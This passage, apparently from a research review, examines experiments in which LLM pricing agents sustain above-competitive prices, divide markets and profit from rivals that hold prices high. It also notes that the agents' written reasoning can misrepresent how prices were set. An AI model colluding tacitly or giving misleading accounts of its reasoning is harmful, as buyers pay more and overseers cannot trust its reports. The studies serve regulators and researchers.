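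In fact, every game lasted exactly 15 rounds, but the prompt showed only the current round number, so the players couldn't reason backwards from the last round. A player earns 5 by defecting against a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 by cooperating against a defector. With these payoffs, the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation if players believe that another round is at least 50 percent likely. Cooperation that had looked like a departure from equilibrium could therefore have been equilibrium behaviour, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the comparison.

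A separate error made cooperation seem to decline as the game went on. The program limited each reply to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), including hidden reasoning. Moonshot's reasoning model Kimi K2 often reached the limit before giving an answer, and the program recorded its empty replies as defections in 1,498 of its 1,920 decisions. In the uncorrected data, cooperation across all models fell to 76 percent. Among valid replies, it fell only from 94.5 percent in the first two rounds to 89.5 percent in rounds 11 to 15.

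The first version had credited Kimi K2 with "strategic defection timing". A pricing experiment could go wrong similarly if its program filled in missing replies. Substituting a low price could make prices appear to collapse near the end of a run, while repeating the previous price could make a market look stable when the agents had stopped answering.

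## Experiments that change what agents observe and remember

Most of the text a pricing agent reads each period is a record of earlier periods. Experimenters decide how far back that record goes, whether it includes the rival's prices and whether it lists every period or only averages. Bichler and colleagues found near-monopoly prices with one interface and nearly competitive prices with another, but the interfaces differed in the form of the agent's answer, whether the agent saw rival prices, how the history was presented and how often the agent made decisions. To find out which differences mattered, they varied these features one at a time and then in combination.

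### From the control to the full bundle

The control was the usual logit duopoly, with Gemini 3 Flash setting both prices. As in Fish and colleagues' design, each agent read its own notes and a raw, period-by-period history of up to 100 past periods before each decision. Each agent had the profit prompt and could set any price. Each version had five runs of 300 decisions per firm.

| Change from the control | Average index | Average price |
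|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | $1.91 |
| Price chosen from a list of 21 | 1.09 | $1.95 |
| Probabilities over the 21 prices | 1.07 | $1.94 |
| Rival's prices hidden | 0.56 | $1.73 |
| History summarized | 0.53 | $1.71 |
| Summary, rival hidden | 0.31 | $1.61 |
| Listed price, summary, rival hidden | 0.34 | $1.63 |
| Probabilities, summary, rival hidden | 0.24 | $1.59 |
| Listed price, raw history of 5 periods | 1.13 | $1.96 |
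| Listed price, one decision per 50 periods | 1.00 | $1.91 |
| Probabilities, one decision per 50 periods | 1.04 | $1.93 |
| Full bundle: probabilities, summary, rival hidden, one decision per 50 periods | 0.13 | $1.53 |

How agents gave their prices hardly mattered. Prices stayed at the monopoly level whether agents chose from a list or gave probabilities from which the program drew a price. The scores for these versions, 1.09 and 1.07, are above 1 partly because of the scale. A list of prices has its own equilibria, so Bichler and colleagues scored these versions on a scale where $1.49 is 0 and $1.91 is 1. On the control's scale, the scores would be about 1.05 and 1.03.

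Hiding the rival's prices lowered the average index to 0.56, but the five runs ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93. The highest was within the control's range of 0.92 to 1.01, so agents could still reach near-monopoly prices without seeing each other's prices, though less reliably. In theory, a firm in this market can detect a rival's price cut from its own sales. But the agents did not know the demand formula, and in most runs they seem either not to have detected price cuts this way or not to have acted on them.

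The summary had one row for each price the agent had charged, showing how often the agent had used it, the average sales and profit, the best and latest profit, a trend, and the rival's average price in those periods. It left out most of the order of events. An agent could see that $1.80 had usually earned more than $1.60, but not that its rival had raised its price just after the agent did. The average index fell to 0.53, and all five runs were below every control run. If summarizing had no effect, the chance of this result would be 1 in 252.

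Bichler and colleagues call a change robust only if every run falls below the control's range. Summarizing passes this test. Hiding the rival's prices fails it, but the failure shows that the effect is uneven rather than absent. The averages, 0.53 and 0.56, are too close to establish which change matters more with only five runs each.

Making both changes lowered the index only to 0.31, compared with about 0.12 if their effects had simply added up. Perhaps both remove information about how the rival responded to the agent's last move. Shuffling the rows of the raw history would test this, since it would remove their order but keep every number.

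Shortening the price history did not lower prices. Agents that chose from the list scored 1.13 with a five-period history and 1.09 with a 100-period one. They did not need a long price history to keep prices up, but they may still have relied on their notes, which could contain information about earlier periods. Riemer and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, instead removed the notes and kept the price history, so neither study removed both. Their agents, which ran on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, still priced above Nash.

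Less frequent decisions had little effect as long as agents saw raw histories and rival prices. In theory, agents need a higher discount factor, 0.98, to sustain the joint-profit price when prices are fixed for 50 periods. But the prompt asked for long-run profit without stating a discount factor, so the agents may have been patient enough. Bichler and colleagues warn that these two scores are based on little evidence, because they cover the last 100 periods, which include only two decisions. However, the agents made the same choice in each of their last 50 decisions, so a longer window would probably give similar scores.

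With the full bundle, the index was 0.13 over the final third of each run (5,000 periods) and 0.14 over the last 100 periods. Consumer surplus, the value buyers receive beyond what they pay, was about $66 per 100 potential buyers, compared with $34 in the control and $71.50 at the Nash price. The low prices also look like competition rather than confusion. In the versions that combined summaries with hidden prices, the two firms could together have gained only $1 to $3 a period by each switching to its best reply, compared with about $14 to $18 in the control and the other high-price versions.

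Bichler and colleagues treat the sizes of these effects as evidence about the mechanism rather than as precise estimates, because single runs of the information treatments varied so widely. The low-price agents were also still searching when their runs ended, so longer runs might have produced higher or lower prices. In their last 50 decisions, agents repeated their previous price 92 percent of the time in the control, 55 percent with a summary and hidden prices, and 2 percent with the full bundle.

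All of these runs used one model and the profit prompt. No one has tested in this market whether information matters as much with the undercutting prompt, which leads to lower prices.

### Reasoning about the rival or searching for profit

Bichler and colleagues explain the results by how each interface affects the model's reasoning. When the agent sees a raw record of both firms' prices, it considers how its rival will react. It may then reject a price cut that would raise its profit now because the rival might cut its price too. When the agent sees a summary of its own results, it searches for a good price by finding those that have earned the most and trying others nearby.

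The evidence comes from a program that searched each of the agents' notes for fixed lists of keywords. One group of keywords covered the rival, with terms such as "price war", "retaliate" and "undercut". The other covered the agent's own results, such as prices that had worked, prices that had failed and small tests of neighbouring prices.

| Version | Notes with a keyword about the rival | Average index |
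|---|---|---|
| Control | 98% | 0.97 |
| Probabilities | 96% | 1.07 |
| History summarized | 82% | 0.53 |
| Rival's prices hidden | 45% | 0.56 |
| Listed price, summary, rival hidden | 6% | 0.34 |
| Probabilities, summary, rival hidden | 3% | 0.24 |

In the last two versions, about 70 percent of the notes contained a keyword about the agent's own results. The information the agents received had a large effect on both their notes and prices, while the form of the answer had little effect on either.

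Notes and prices match less closely in the middle of the table. Summarizing the history and hiding the rival's prices lowered the index by almost the same amount, yet agents with summaries still wrote about their rivals in 82 percent of notes. If prices fell because agents paid less attention to their rivals, summarizing should have had a much smaller effect than hiding. Some of the drop in rival keywords is also unavoidable, because an agent that never sees a rival's price has less to write about.

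Bichler and colleagues checked 66 randomly chosen keyword matches and found that 58 expressed the intended idea, but they did not estimate how many relevant passages the keywords missed. They also caution that notes may not reveal how a model reached its decision. Riemer and colleagues, for example, moved their model's pricing from near Nash to well above it by altering its internal activations, but LLM judges found no matching change in its written reasoning.

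Prices provide a stronger test of the search explanation. In the market for identical goods, agents that saw summaries of their own results and gave new probabilities every 25 or 50 periods ended 5 percent of the way from cost to the monopoly price, compared with 85 percent for agents that saw raw histories and rival prices. The 25-period agents had a neutral prompt and the 50-period agents had the profit prompt, but this difference in wording, which mattered a lot in other experiments, had no visible effect here.

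Bichler and colleagues then wrote a simple algorithm to imitate the 25-period agents. It gives each price k on the list a score:

score(k) = recent profit at k − β₁ × recent failures at k − β₂ × (steps by which k exceeds the most-used recent price)

A failure is a period in which the price sold nothing. The last term applies only to prices above the most-used one. The algorithm, which has no model of the rival, puts more probability on prices with higher scores, adds some tests of slightly higher prices, and mixes the result with the prices it has charged recently.

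The researchers fitted the algorithm to some runs and replaced the LLM with it in others, against the same opponents. Across 70 games, its final price differed from the LLM's by 0.020 on average, within a price range of 0.26. A rule that raised the price after a sale and lowered it after a failure differed by 0.063. The algorithm came closer to the LLM's price than even rules given the rival's prices and the demand formula. An agent that only searches over its own profits can therefore produce much of the observed behaviour, including the fall to competitive prices when it plays a copy of itself.

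These agents' notes can also be a misleading guide to how they set prices. About 90 percent of the notes mentioned failed prices, but the fitted value of β₁, the separate penalty for failure, was close to zero. Failures still matter because they lower the recent profit at that price, but prices drift down mainly because the agents are cautious about higher ones.

The algorithm is less informative about the logit duopoly, where both firms always sell something and the failure signal would never appear. Bichler and colleagues did not fit the algorithm to that duopoly, so the explanation for the drop from 0.97 to 0.13 still depends mainly on the notes.

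### When one seller knows less

Keppo and colleagues tested two patient DeepSeek sellers with equal and unequal access to each other's past prices. Prices averaged 22 percent above the Nash level when access was equal and 7 percent above it when one seller had less data. The price-elevation index fell from about 0.73 to about 0.23.

Keppo and colleagues had predicted a fall, because sellers with poor data often miss price cuts in their model. The size of the fall is harder to explain this way. With the profits of the logit duopoly and a discount factor of 0.95, undercutting the joint-profit price would be profitable only if the rival noticed fewer than about 3 percent of cuts. A seller that can see its own sales should notice far more than that. The agents must either be very poor at reading their sales figures or have failed to settle on a high price for reasons outside the model.

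Prices may have fallen because the sellers had different information or because one of them had too little, and the result fits both equally well. A market with two data-poor sellers would distinguish between these explanations, but Keppo and colleagues' main results do not include one. The closest comparison is Bichler and colleagues' hidden-price version, in which neither firm saw the other's prices and the index averaged 0.56. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the gap between 0.56 and 0.23 is at most a hint that unequal information reduces coordination more than missing information alone.

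The distinction matters for policy. Keppo and colleagues connect their result to the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which makes software that recommends rents, over the sharing of data between competitors. A general ban on sharing would leave every seller with less data, which is closer to what Bichler and colleagues tested. They suggest that platforms could give pricing agents delayed or summarized market data, but do not claim that this would always lower prices. In some of their markets with two different interfaces, an agent that could not see its rival's prices still learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable.

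### When agents see only the total

In the games that Yao and colleagues studied, an agent's payoff depends only on its own action and the sum of everyone else's, so it can calculate its profit without seeing each rival's individual action. It doesn't need to see them to punish cheating either, because it can tell from a rise in the total that somebody has cheated and can punish everyone at once by returning to Nash output.

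The agents nevertheless behaved differently. When groups of more than two could see every individual action, they learned to cooperate much as pairs did. When they saw only the sum of the actions, they did not approach the cooperative outcome and acted "somewhat erratically". Yao and colleagues infer that the agents care about fairness and are not fully rational, because they treat mathematically equivalent problems differently.

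A simpler possible explanation is that the condition with only aggregate information, as Yao and colleagues define it, also conceals the number of rivals. In their Cournot example, the best total output for the group is 7.5 units, which means 3.75 each for two firms but 2.5 each for three. An agent that doesn't know the number of firms cannot work out its share. The prompt that produced cooperation in the bidding game also included instructions to match or punish an opponent's bids, which is hard when agents see only a sum.

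Yao and colleagues include the effect in a formula for how much weight, θ, an agent gives to the others' payoffs in the next round:

θ = max(ε, I) × (rounds left / total rounds) × exp(−λE)

Here I is 1 when agents see individual actions and 0 when they see only the total, E is the amount by which rivals exceeded the cooperative level, and ε and λ are constants. If ε is small, agents that see only the total give almost no weight to anyone else. But the researchers built the formula from the agents' explanations and choices, so it describes the result but doesn't test it. They also give no effect size or number of runs for this comparison.

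Huck and colleagues found the opposite effect in people, whose quantity-setting markets became more competitive when they could see each rival's output and profit. Those people could copy the most profitable rival, whereas Yao and colleagues' agents saw actions but not profits, and so had less reason to imitate. Showing LLM agents their rivals' profits as well could reveal whether they tend to imitate the most profitable one too.

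### The opening history

The experimenter can also change what agents observe by choosing the first entries in their history. In most of the studies so far, agents start with an empty history and set their first prices freely, so those prices can be far apart.

Riemer and colleagues began the price history with an invented round, drawing each firm's price at random from within five cents of the Nash price. Early trials had shown that agents needed to explore before they found a reasonable price. The researchers wanted to know whether agents that started out believing in competitive prices would keep to them or move away. They ran 20 markets of 300 periods each in the usual logit duopoly.

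Prices rose, averaging $1.67 (0.43 on the index) over all 300 periods, with a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus seven cents. With GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, prices rose less from a similar opening, averaging $1.55 (0.18). Most pricing studies average only the last part of a run. If prices climbed gradually, these averages understate the final prices.

Starting agents near the Nash price rules out the possibility that their high final prices were simply their opening guesses, which a free start leaves open. Riemer and colleagues told agents that their cost was $1 and that no customer would pay more than $2.89. An agent with no other information might guess halfway between the two, at about $1.95, which is two cents above the price that maximizes joint profit. If two agents opened there and then stopped experimenting, they would appear to have colluded almost perfectly. Agents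 that begin at $1.47 and end at $1.67 must have raised their prices themselves.

Riemer and colleagues report no runs without the planted round, so their design can't show how high prices would go otherwise. The planted round may have held prices down, and the modest rise for GPT-5.4 could mean either that the model is more competitive or that it relies more on the prices it is shown. Their other results suggest that early rounds matter. They restarted ten runs from every round and simulated the next ten rounds several times to see which rounds most affected later profit. The first two always had an outsized effect, and the researchers excluded them from the rest of that analysis.

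How much the opening prices matter probably depends on how soon agents stop exploring. Bichler and colleagues' control agents had almost stopped changing their prices by the end of their runs, and Yao and colleagues' agents explored so little under the plain many-round prompt that the outcome depended on where they began. Such agents could settle on different prices in the same market depending on whether they start near the Nash price or the monopoly price. Running the same specification from both starting points, and from an empty history, would show whether agents reach the same price each time or stay near the first one they see.

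## Experiments that change the number and mix of sellers

Most LLM experiments so far have two firms, both run by the same model. Many real markets have more sellers, and those sellers may buy their pricing software from different vendors. In theory, patient agents could sustain the price that maximizes their joint profit even with five sellers, but human participants who set quantities stopped colluding once there were four.

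### From two sellers to five

Keppo and colleagues added a third, fourth and fifth patient DeepSeek seller to their logit market, with ten runs for each number of sellers. They report prices 22 percent above the competitive level with two sellers, 36 percent with three, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. All four figures use the two-seller Nash price of $1.47 as the competitive level, but the Nash price falls as sellers enter. The table shows the figures recalculated with the Nash price for each number of sellers, using the same demand formula.

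| Sellers | Price | Nash price | Joint-profit price | Published elevation | Elevation over own Nash price | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 22% | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 11% | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 3% | 15% | 0.26 |

Prices with five sellers were therefore not almost competitive, although the published figure suggests they were. Even 15 percent is probably too low, because none of the five-seller runs met the stopping rule, and for such runs Keppo and colleagues report the lowest price that any seller charged in period 1,000, not the average.

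They conclude that classical theory holds for LLM agents, because additional sellers make collusion harder. Prices fell as sellers were added beyond the third, but three sellers colluded more fully than two and reached the joint-profit price exactly. This may be partly luck, because the joint-profit price for three sellers under these demand settings is a round number, $2.00, which agents could have settled on without knowing that it was the most profitable. A market with a joint-profit price of, say, $2.07 would test this.

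Their other evidence is that markets with more sellers took longer to settle, averaging 195 periods with two sellers, 208 with three and 542 with four. Some of that delay comes from the stopping rule, because more sellers have to keep their prices close together for the required 100 periods. If each seller independently strayed in one period out of 500, two sellers would get through 100 periods without a stray 67 percent of the time, and five sellers only 37 percent, even though each seller was just as steady.

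### LLMs against other algorithms

Keppo and colleagues also paired a patient DeepSeek seller with a Q-learning program that had trained against another Q-learning program. They froze the program after training in ten runs and let it keep learning in ten others. No run met the stopping rule. The lowest final price averaged $1.51 against the frozen program (2 percent above the Nash price) and $1.58 against the learning one (8 percent above).

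They say that this pairing disrupts collusion entirely, but its price of $1.58 is as high as the one their two LLM sellers reached with unequal data, a result they class as moderate collusion. The Q-learning pairings were less stable than the unequal-data pairs, but they did not always give buyers lower prices.

Keppo and colleagues suggest that Q-learning programs cannot interpret an LLM's cooperative signals. A simpler explanation is that the program had learned to play against one particular rival and then faced a different one. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn found that collusion between Q-learning programs also broke down outside their training environment, with no LLM involved. The program may also have been poorly trained. Under the published exploration schedule, it would try only about 250 random prices during training, whereas each of Calvano's programs had 3,375 estimates to fill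 in.

Mixing algorithms can also raise prices. In Bichler and colleagues' market for identical goods, buyers received 95 percent of the surplus when both sellers were LLM agents that worked from summaries and updated every 25 periods. When one of these agents faced a standard learning algorithm instead, buyers received 72 to 84 percent. The standard algorithms were still experimenting with high prices when the 2,000 periods ended, and the LLM profited by charging a little less. It earned 71 to 72 percent of the two firms' combined profit against each of four algorithms, with ten runs per pairing.

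An LLM reached the monopoly price against a very simple rule that raised its price one step after any sale and lowered it one step after a period with no sales. From period 3 the LLM matched the rule's price exactly, so both firms always sold something and the rule kept raising its price. Both prices reached the highest permitted level in period 21 and stayed there. A more capable opponent, an algorithm that could calculate what every price would have earned, kept its price just below the LLM's high price and earned 71 percent of the profit. After about 200 periods the LLM abandoned its high price and both prices fell. These two results come from one run each, but they make it hard to treat algorithmic diversity as a safeguard in itself.

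### A larger and a smaller model

Pairing two sizes of the same model barely changed the price. When Keppo and colleagues matched their 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a 14-billion-parameter version, prices averaged $1.78, 21 percent above the Nash price, compared with $1.80 for two large models. Prices took 458 periods to settle instead of 195.

In the one run they describe in detail, the large model held a steady price early on while the small one experimented. The small model settled near $1.80 and the large one at $1.75. They call the large model the leader, but it ended up with the lower price and the higher profit, about $34 per 100 potential buyers compared with $30 for the small model. The large model's profit is slightly more than it would earn if both charged the price that maximizes their joint profit. Without a market of two small models for comparison, we can't tell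 whether the large model was keeping the price high or the small one would have priced just as high without the large model.

### Four models in every combination

Lee provides the most systematic evidence on mixing models, from four-firm logit markets run in September 2026. The firms used the cheapest model from each of four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee tested 11 compositions: four with a single model, six with two firms on each of two models, and one with all four models. Lee ran each composition 20 times for 200 periods and reports results from the last 50 periods.

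The table gives prices and the profit version of the index. The "parts" columns show what a mixed market would score if its score equaled the average for its members' single-model markets. A run counts as settled if at most five of its last 50 periods contain a price change of more than half a cent.

| Market | Price | Price, parts | Profit index | Profit index, parts | Settled runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
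| Claude | 1.91 | – | 0.79 | – | 19 |
| Gemini | 2.29 | – | 0.72 | – | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | – | 0.24 | – | 14 |
| GPT | 2.62 | – | −0.15 | – | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 2.10 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 1.90 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 1.71 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 2.46 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | 2.27 | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 |
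| GPT and DeepSeek | 1.55 | 2.07 | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 |
| All four | 1.41 | 2.08 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 |

Profits differed widely across the single-model markets, although the demand, prompt and information were the same. Claude firms captured 79 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, Gemini firms 72 percent and DeepSeek firms 24 percent. GPT firms captured none because they priced too high.

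Some of these averages combine very different runs. Half of the DeepSeek runs ended near the Nash price and the other half between 1.6 and 2.2. Sixteen Gemini runs came close to monopoly profit, but in the other four the price stayed at 3.00, where each firm earned less than half of its Nash profit. The agents in those four runs called this a stable cooperative equilibrium. Prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2 in fourteen GPT runs and fell below cost in two others.

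The agents' notes are a poor guide to these differences. DeepSeek mentioned price wars in 53 percent of periods and Claude in only 4 percent, yet Claude's prices were much higher. Fish and colleagues linked worries about price wars to high prices within a single model, but that link evidently doesn't hold between models.

### Why a mixed market is not the average of its parts

In most of Lee's markets, prices depended on the firms' opening prices and on when the firms stopped changing them. All 220 Gemini firms opened at 3.00 and all 220 Claude firms at 2.50. DeepSeek firms opened at 2.74 on average and GPT firms at 1.87. Prices then fell quickly for about 30 periods. During that time, Gemini and Claude firms lowered their prices about half the time right after a rival undercut them. Later they did so only about one time in five, so market prices largely stayed where they were.

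A high opening price can benefit other firms for the rest of the run. DeepSeek firms had a profit index of 0.24 in DeepSeek-only markets and 0.87 alongside Gemini. Claude's opening prices were lower, and competition from DeepSeek pushed them down further before prices stopped changing. Averaging the results from single-model markets misses this effect because each model's early prices affect the prices at which its rivals settle.

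The opening prices may come from the prompt. Lee told every agent that its cost was 1 and that prices must lie between 0 and 5. Gemini's opening price of 3.00 is halfway between the cost and the upper limit, and Claude's 2.50 is the middle of the permitted range. If the models chose their prices this way, lowering the limit to 4 would move Gemini's opening price to 2.50 and Claude's to 2.00, and might lower the final prices as well. The label "high-price model" would then partly reflect an arbitrary price limit.

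GPT affected mixed markets differently, by keeping prices from settling. Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT firms, compared with 102 of the 120 without them. GPT firms kept adjusting their prices slightly towards their rivals' prices, and the rivals responded to each change. Lee concludes that a single participant can determine a market's stability, but half of the firms in the two-model markets with GPT ran on it. Only the market with all four models had a single GPT firm, and prices settled in 5 of its 20 runs.

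Lee finds no overall effect of mixing models on collusion. The profit index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, a gap that could be due to chance. The effects of individual mixtures are also uncertain. None remains significant in the main test after correcting for seven comparisons, though a second test supports the drop in profit when all four models compete. The result for Gemini and GPT changed direction between two batches of ten runs.

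For a regulator concerned with what buyers pay, the data are more favourable to mixing than Lee's summary. In all seven mixed markets, the average price was below the average for the same models in single-model markets, though by only two cents for Gemini and Claude. On a scale where buyers' surplus is 0 at the monopoly price and 1 at the Nash price, the single-model markets average 0.17 and the mixed markets 0.55. The profit index hides much of this gain. GPT's overpriced markets already score low on it, so a mixture that brings prices down to a competitive level can look no less collusive than its component models do on their own.

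Mixing models also determines which ones earn more. In shared markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That six-cent difference helped give DeepSeek a profit index 0.28 higher than Gemini's. The gap lasted because Gemini seldom responded, which is more interesting than the simple arithmetic that a slightly cheaper firm earns more when prices are high. Lee compares this to price leadership, in which the firm that keeps prices up sells less while its followers undercut it slightly and sell more. With all four models present, the ranking changed slightly, and Claude finished just ahead of DeepSeek.

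### One seller holds the price up, another profits

Bichler and colleagues found a similar pattern in a market for identical goods where every firm used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, but the firms had different interfaces. In this pattern, which they call "anchor-and-harvest", one firm holds or keeps returning to a high price, and another takes the sales by pricing below it. Each market described here is a single 300-period run, so the numbers illustrate what can happen but don't measure how often it does.

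In one run, the first firm read the full price history and named a price, while the second read a summary and gave probabilities. Each could see the other's prices. In the last 100 periods, the first firm always charged 0.36, the highest price buyers would pay. The second matched that price two thirds of the time and charged one step less the rest of the time, which earned it 66 percent of the two firms' combined profit. Together they made 98 percent of the monopoly profit.

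When the second firm could not see its rival's price, the market moved in cycles and the average price fell to 0.26, still far above cost. The second firm learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, and it earned 71 percent of the profit despite having less information.

Small changes to the setup can change which firm profits more. In one version, both firms named a price, but one had the full history and the other had a summary. The firm with the summary earned 86 percent of the profit when it could see its rival's prices, but only 25 percent when it couldn't. Bichler and colleagues repeated the version with visible prices using GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model. With reasoning turned off, the two firms held the monopoly price and split the profit equally. With medium reasoning, the firm with the full history took 96 percent, the reverse of the Gemini result.

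The runs with more sellers also don't support a simple rule about how the number of sellers affects prices. When three firms all had the full history and named prices, prices averaged 0.26 and repeatedly fell and recovered. Four such firms settled at the 0.36 ceiling from period 74 and shared the profit equally. But in a three-firm market that combined this interface with the one that gives probabilities, prices ended between 0.112 and 0.118, close to the competitive level. Each market was run only once, so these results can't show that four sellers collude more than three, but the four-firm run shows that four LLM sellers can hold a monopoly price even when any one of them could take every buyer with a small price cut.

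### Does the model matter as much as the environment?

In the available experiments, changing the model moves prices about as much as changing the environment. In Lee's single-model markets, the price-elevation index ranges from 0.24 to 1.78 across models, or to 1.33 without GPT. Bichler and colleagues lowered one model's index from 0.97 to 0.13 by changing its interface, and Keppo and colleagues lowered DeepSeek's from 0.73 to 0 by changing its stated patience. These ranges depend on which models and settings the researchers tried, so they don't show whether the model or the environment matters more in general.

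The two choices also interact. Giving one seller less data lowered Keppo and colleagues' DeepSeek pairs to about 0.23 on the index. Under the same restriction, GPT-5-mini pairs averaged a price of $2.09, or 1.36 on the index, which was lower than with equal data but still above the monopoly price. A regulator who tested only DeepSeek might conclude that limiting data nearly restores competition.

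Standardized tests could make models easier to compare. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) adapted the earlier GPT-4 pricing experiment into a test of collusiveness. It measures how collusive a model's prices are, how well the model finds the best price when it is the only seller, and how consistent its results are between runs. Newer models from the same company tended to be more consistent, which makes differences between models easier to detect but doesn't show whether newer models are more or less collusive. The researchers describe these small-scale results as preliminary.

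In a separate test of patience, they asked 16 models to choose between $100 now and a larger sum later, and the choices implied annual interest rates between 3.8 and 11.4 percent. Even the highest rate corresponds to a discount factor above 0.999 for a firm that reprices daily, so if models bring the same patience to pricing, theory gives no reason to expect these differences to affect collusion. In a follow-up with six models, the choice of model explained 97.9 percent of the variation in implied interest rates, while changing the user's name in the prompt had no significant effect. Because a name is irrelevant to the decision, this result shows that models have stable tendencies, but not that those tendencies have more effect than a change to the goal or the information.

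### What self-play can establish

Self-play, in which every firm runs a copy of the same model, is realistic if one vendor dominates a market, and it is the cleanest setting for measuring the effect of a single environmental change. It also makes coordination unusually easy. Four Gemini firms all open at 3.00 because they are copies of one model, so their prices match before any of them has seen what the others do. Firms with different models have to reach a common price through the prices they set during the game.

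A self-play score is also a poor predictor of how a model will affect other markets. Claude's profit index was 0.79 in self-play, 0.95 alongside Gemini and 0.27 alongside DeepSeek. Self-play also can't show whether a firm would gain by adopting a particular model, since identical firms tend to share the profit equally. Lee didn't test a market in which three firms use one model and the fourth uses another. That is the most useful missing experiment, because a firm faces this situation when it considers switching vendors while its competitors keep theirs.

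## Price setting against quantity setting, compared across studies

In almost every market described so far, the LLM agents set prices. People colluded more when they set prices than when they set quantities, although theory predicts the opposite in some of the same markets. A direct test with LLM agents would keep the agents, costs and buyers the same and change only whether the agents set a price or a quantity. No published experiment appears to have done this, so the comparison rests on separate studies with different models, prompts and demand. Apart from Yao and colleagues' short Cournot games, the evidence on quantity setting comes from three studies.

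These studies are hard to place on a common scale because price-setting and quantity-setting games have different Nash prices. Two of the three Cournot studies also focus mainly on how firms split the market, and the third uses a demand formula under which no price maximizes joint profit.

### Two firms and two goods

Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, were the first to put LLM agents in a Cournot market. Two firms each decide how much to make of two goods, A and B. The price of each good is $100 minus half its total output. In the main version, firm 1's costs are $40 per unit of A and $50 per unit of B, and firm 2's are the reverse. The market runs for 50 rounds, but the agents aren't told that number and are instructed to pursue long-run profit. As in Fish and colleagues' design, each agent keeps files of plans and insights.

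The researchers were looking for market division, in which each firm takes one good and leaves the other to its rival. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), which later used the same market, describes the original results for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. All ten runs with unequal costs ended in division, often with outputs of about 80 and 5 units. The table compares that split with three benchmarks calculated from the demand and cost figures.

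| Outcome for each good | Low-cost firm's output | High-cost firm's output | Price | Profit per firm, both goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cournot Nash equilibrium | 46.7 | 26.7 | $63.33 | $1,444 |
| Division at the monopoly price | 60 | 0 | $70.00 | $1,800 |
| Common split in the original runs | 80 | 5 | $57.50 | $1,438 |
| Equilibrium if firms set prices | 100 | 0 | $50.00 | $1,000 |

With the 80–5 split, the firms had almost completely divided the market, but buyers paid less than the Nash price and the firms earned no more than they would have at Nash. Each firm had taken over the good it could make more cheaply and then produced too much of it. Market division and high prices are therefore separate outcomes, and a study that measures only one provides little evidence about the other.

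Complete market division is a sign of collusion in the Cournot game, where firms set quantities. In the Bertrand game, where firms set prices, it is the competitive outcome, because the low-cost firm would charge just under $50, its rival's cost, and sell to every buyer.

In a later version, Lin and colleagues tested six newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and also measured consumer surplus. Many of the models divided the market, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt buyers. In one GPT-4.1 run, the firms divided the market completely and consumer surplus fell to about 73 percent of its Nash level. If both goods sold in equal amounts, this implies a price of about $68.76, or 0.81 on the index.

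Lin and colleagues interpret the market division as tacit collusion because agents never re-entered a market they had left, even though doing so would have raised their profit at first. At the monopoly price, a firm earning $1,800 could gain another $200 in one round by selling 20 units of its rival's good. If re-entry would send both firms back to the Nash equilibrium, a discount factor of 0.36 is enough to deter it. But agents that had stopped experimenting would also have stayed out, so staying out doesn't show that the agents feared retaliation.

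Two GPT-4.1 agents divided the market in a run with almost equal costs, $49 and $50, which is harder to explain as ordinary specialization. At the Nash equilibrium, the low-cost firm would sell only 51 percent of each good, and re-entering the other market would be worth about $300. Lin and colleagues present this run as a single example, and their significance tests resample rounds within a run, so the tests don't show how often other runs would end the same way.

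### Newer models in the same market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the other two, giving six pairings with 15 runs each. The baseline prompt contained no rule against collusion.

Each run received a score from 0 to 4 based on how far the firms' market shares and specialization exceeded their Nash levels. The average was 3.10, and half the runs scored 4, which is labeled severe collusion in the study. Averages for the six configurations ranged from 2.80 for two Gemini agents to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini against Gemini, so newer models also divided the market.

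However, the score does not take prices into account. A run counts as severe if either firm makes more than about 5.3 times as much of one good as of the other. The 80–5 split is well above that threshold, even though its price is below Nash.

The reported profits also suggest that much of this division did not raise profits above the Nash level. The two firms together earned an average of $79,829 per run. At Nash, they would together earn $2,889 per round, so their total equals fewer than 28 rounds of Nash profit. The agents could see up to 30 past rounds. If the runs lasted 30 rounds, the firms earned 92 percent of Nash profit, and if they lasted 50, as Lin and colleagues' did, only 55 percent. The paper reports a "profit excess" of 26.63, but that number matches the whole run's profit divided by one round of Nash profit, minus one, so it is not evidence that the firms earned many times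 the Nash profit.

### Choosing output and investment

Deshpande and Jacobson report prices directly in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*. Each firm chooses its output and how much to invest in lowering its unit cost for that period. In the two-firm Nash equilibrium, each firm invests the maximum, makes 150 units at $0.50 each and sells them at $1 each, earning $60 after paying for the investment.

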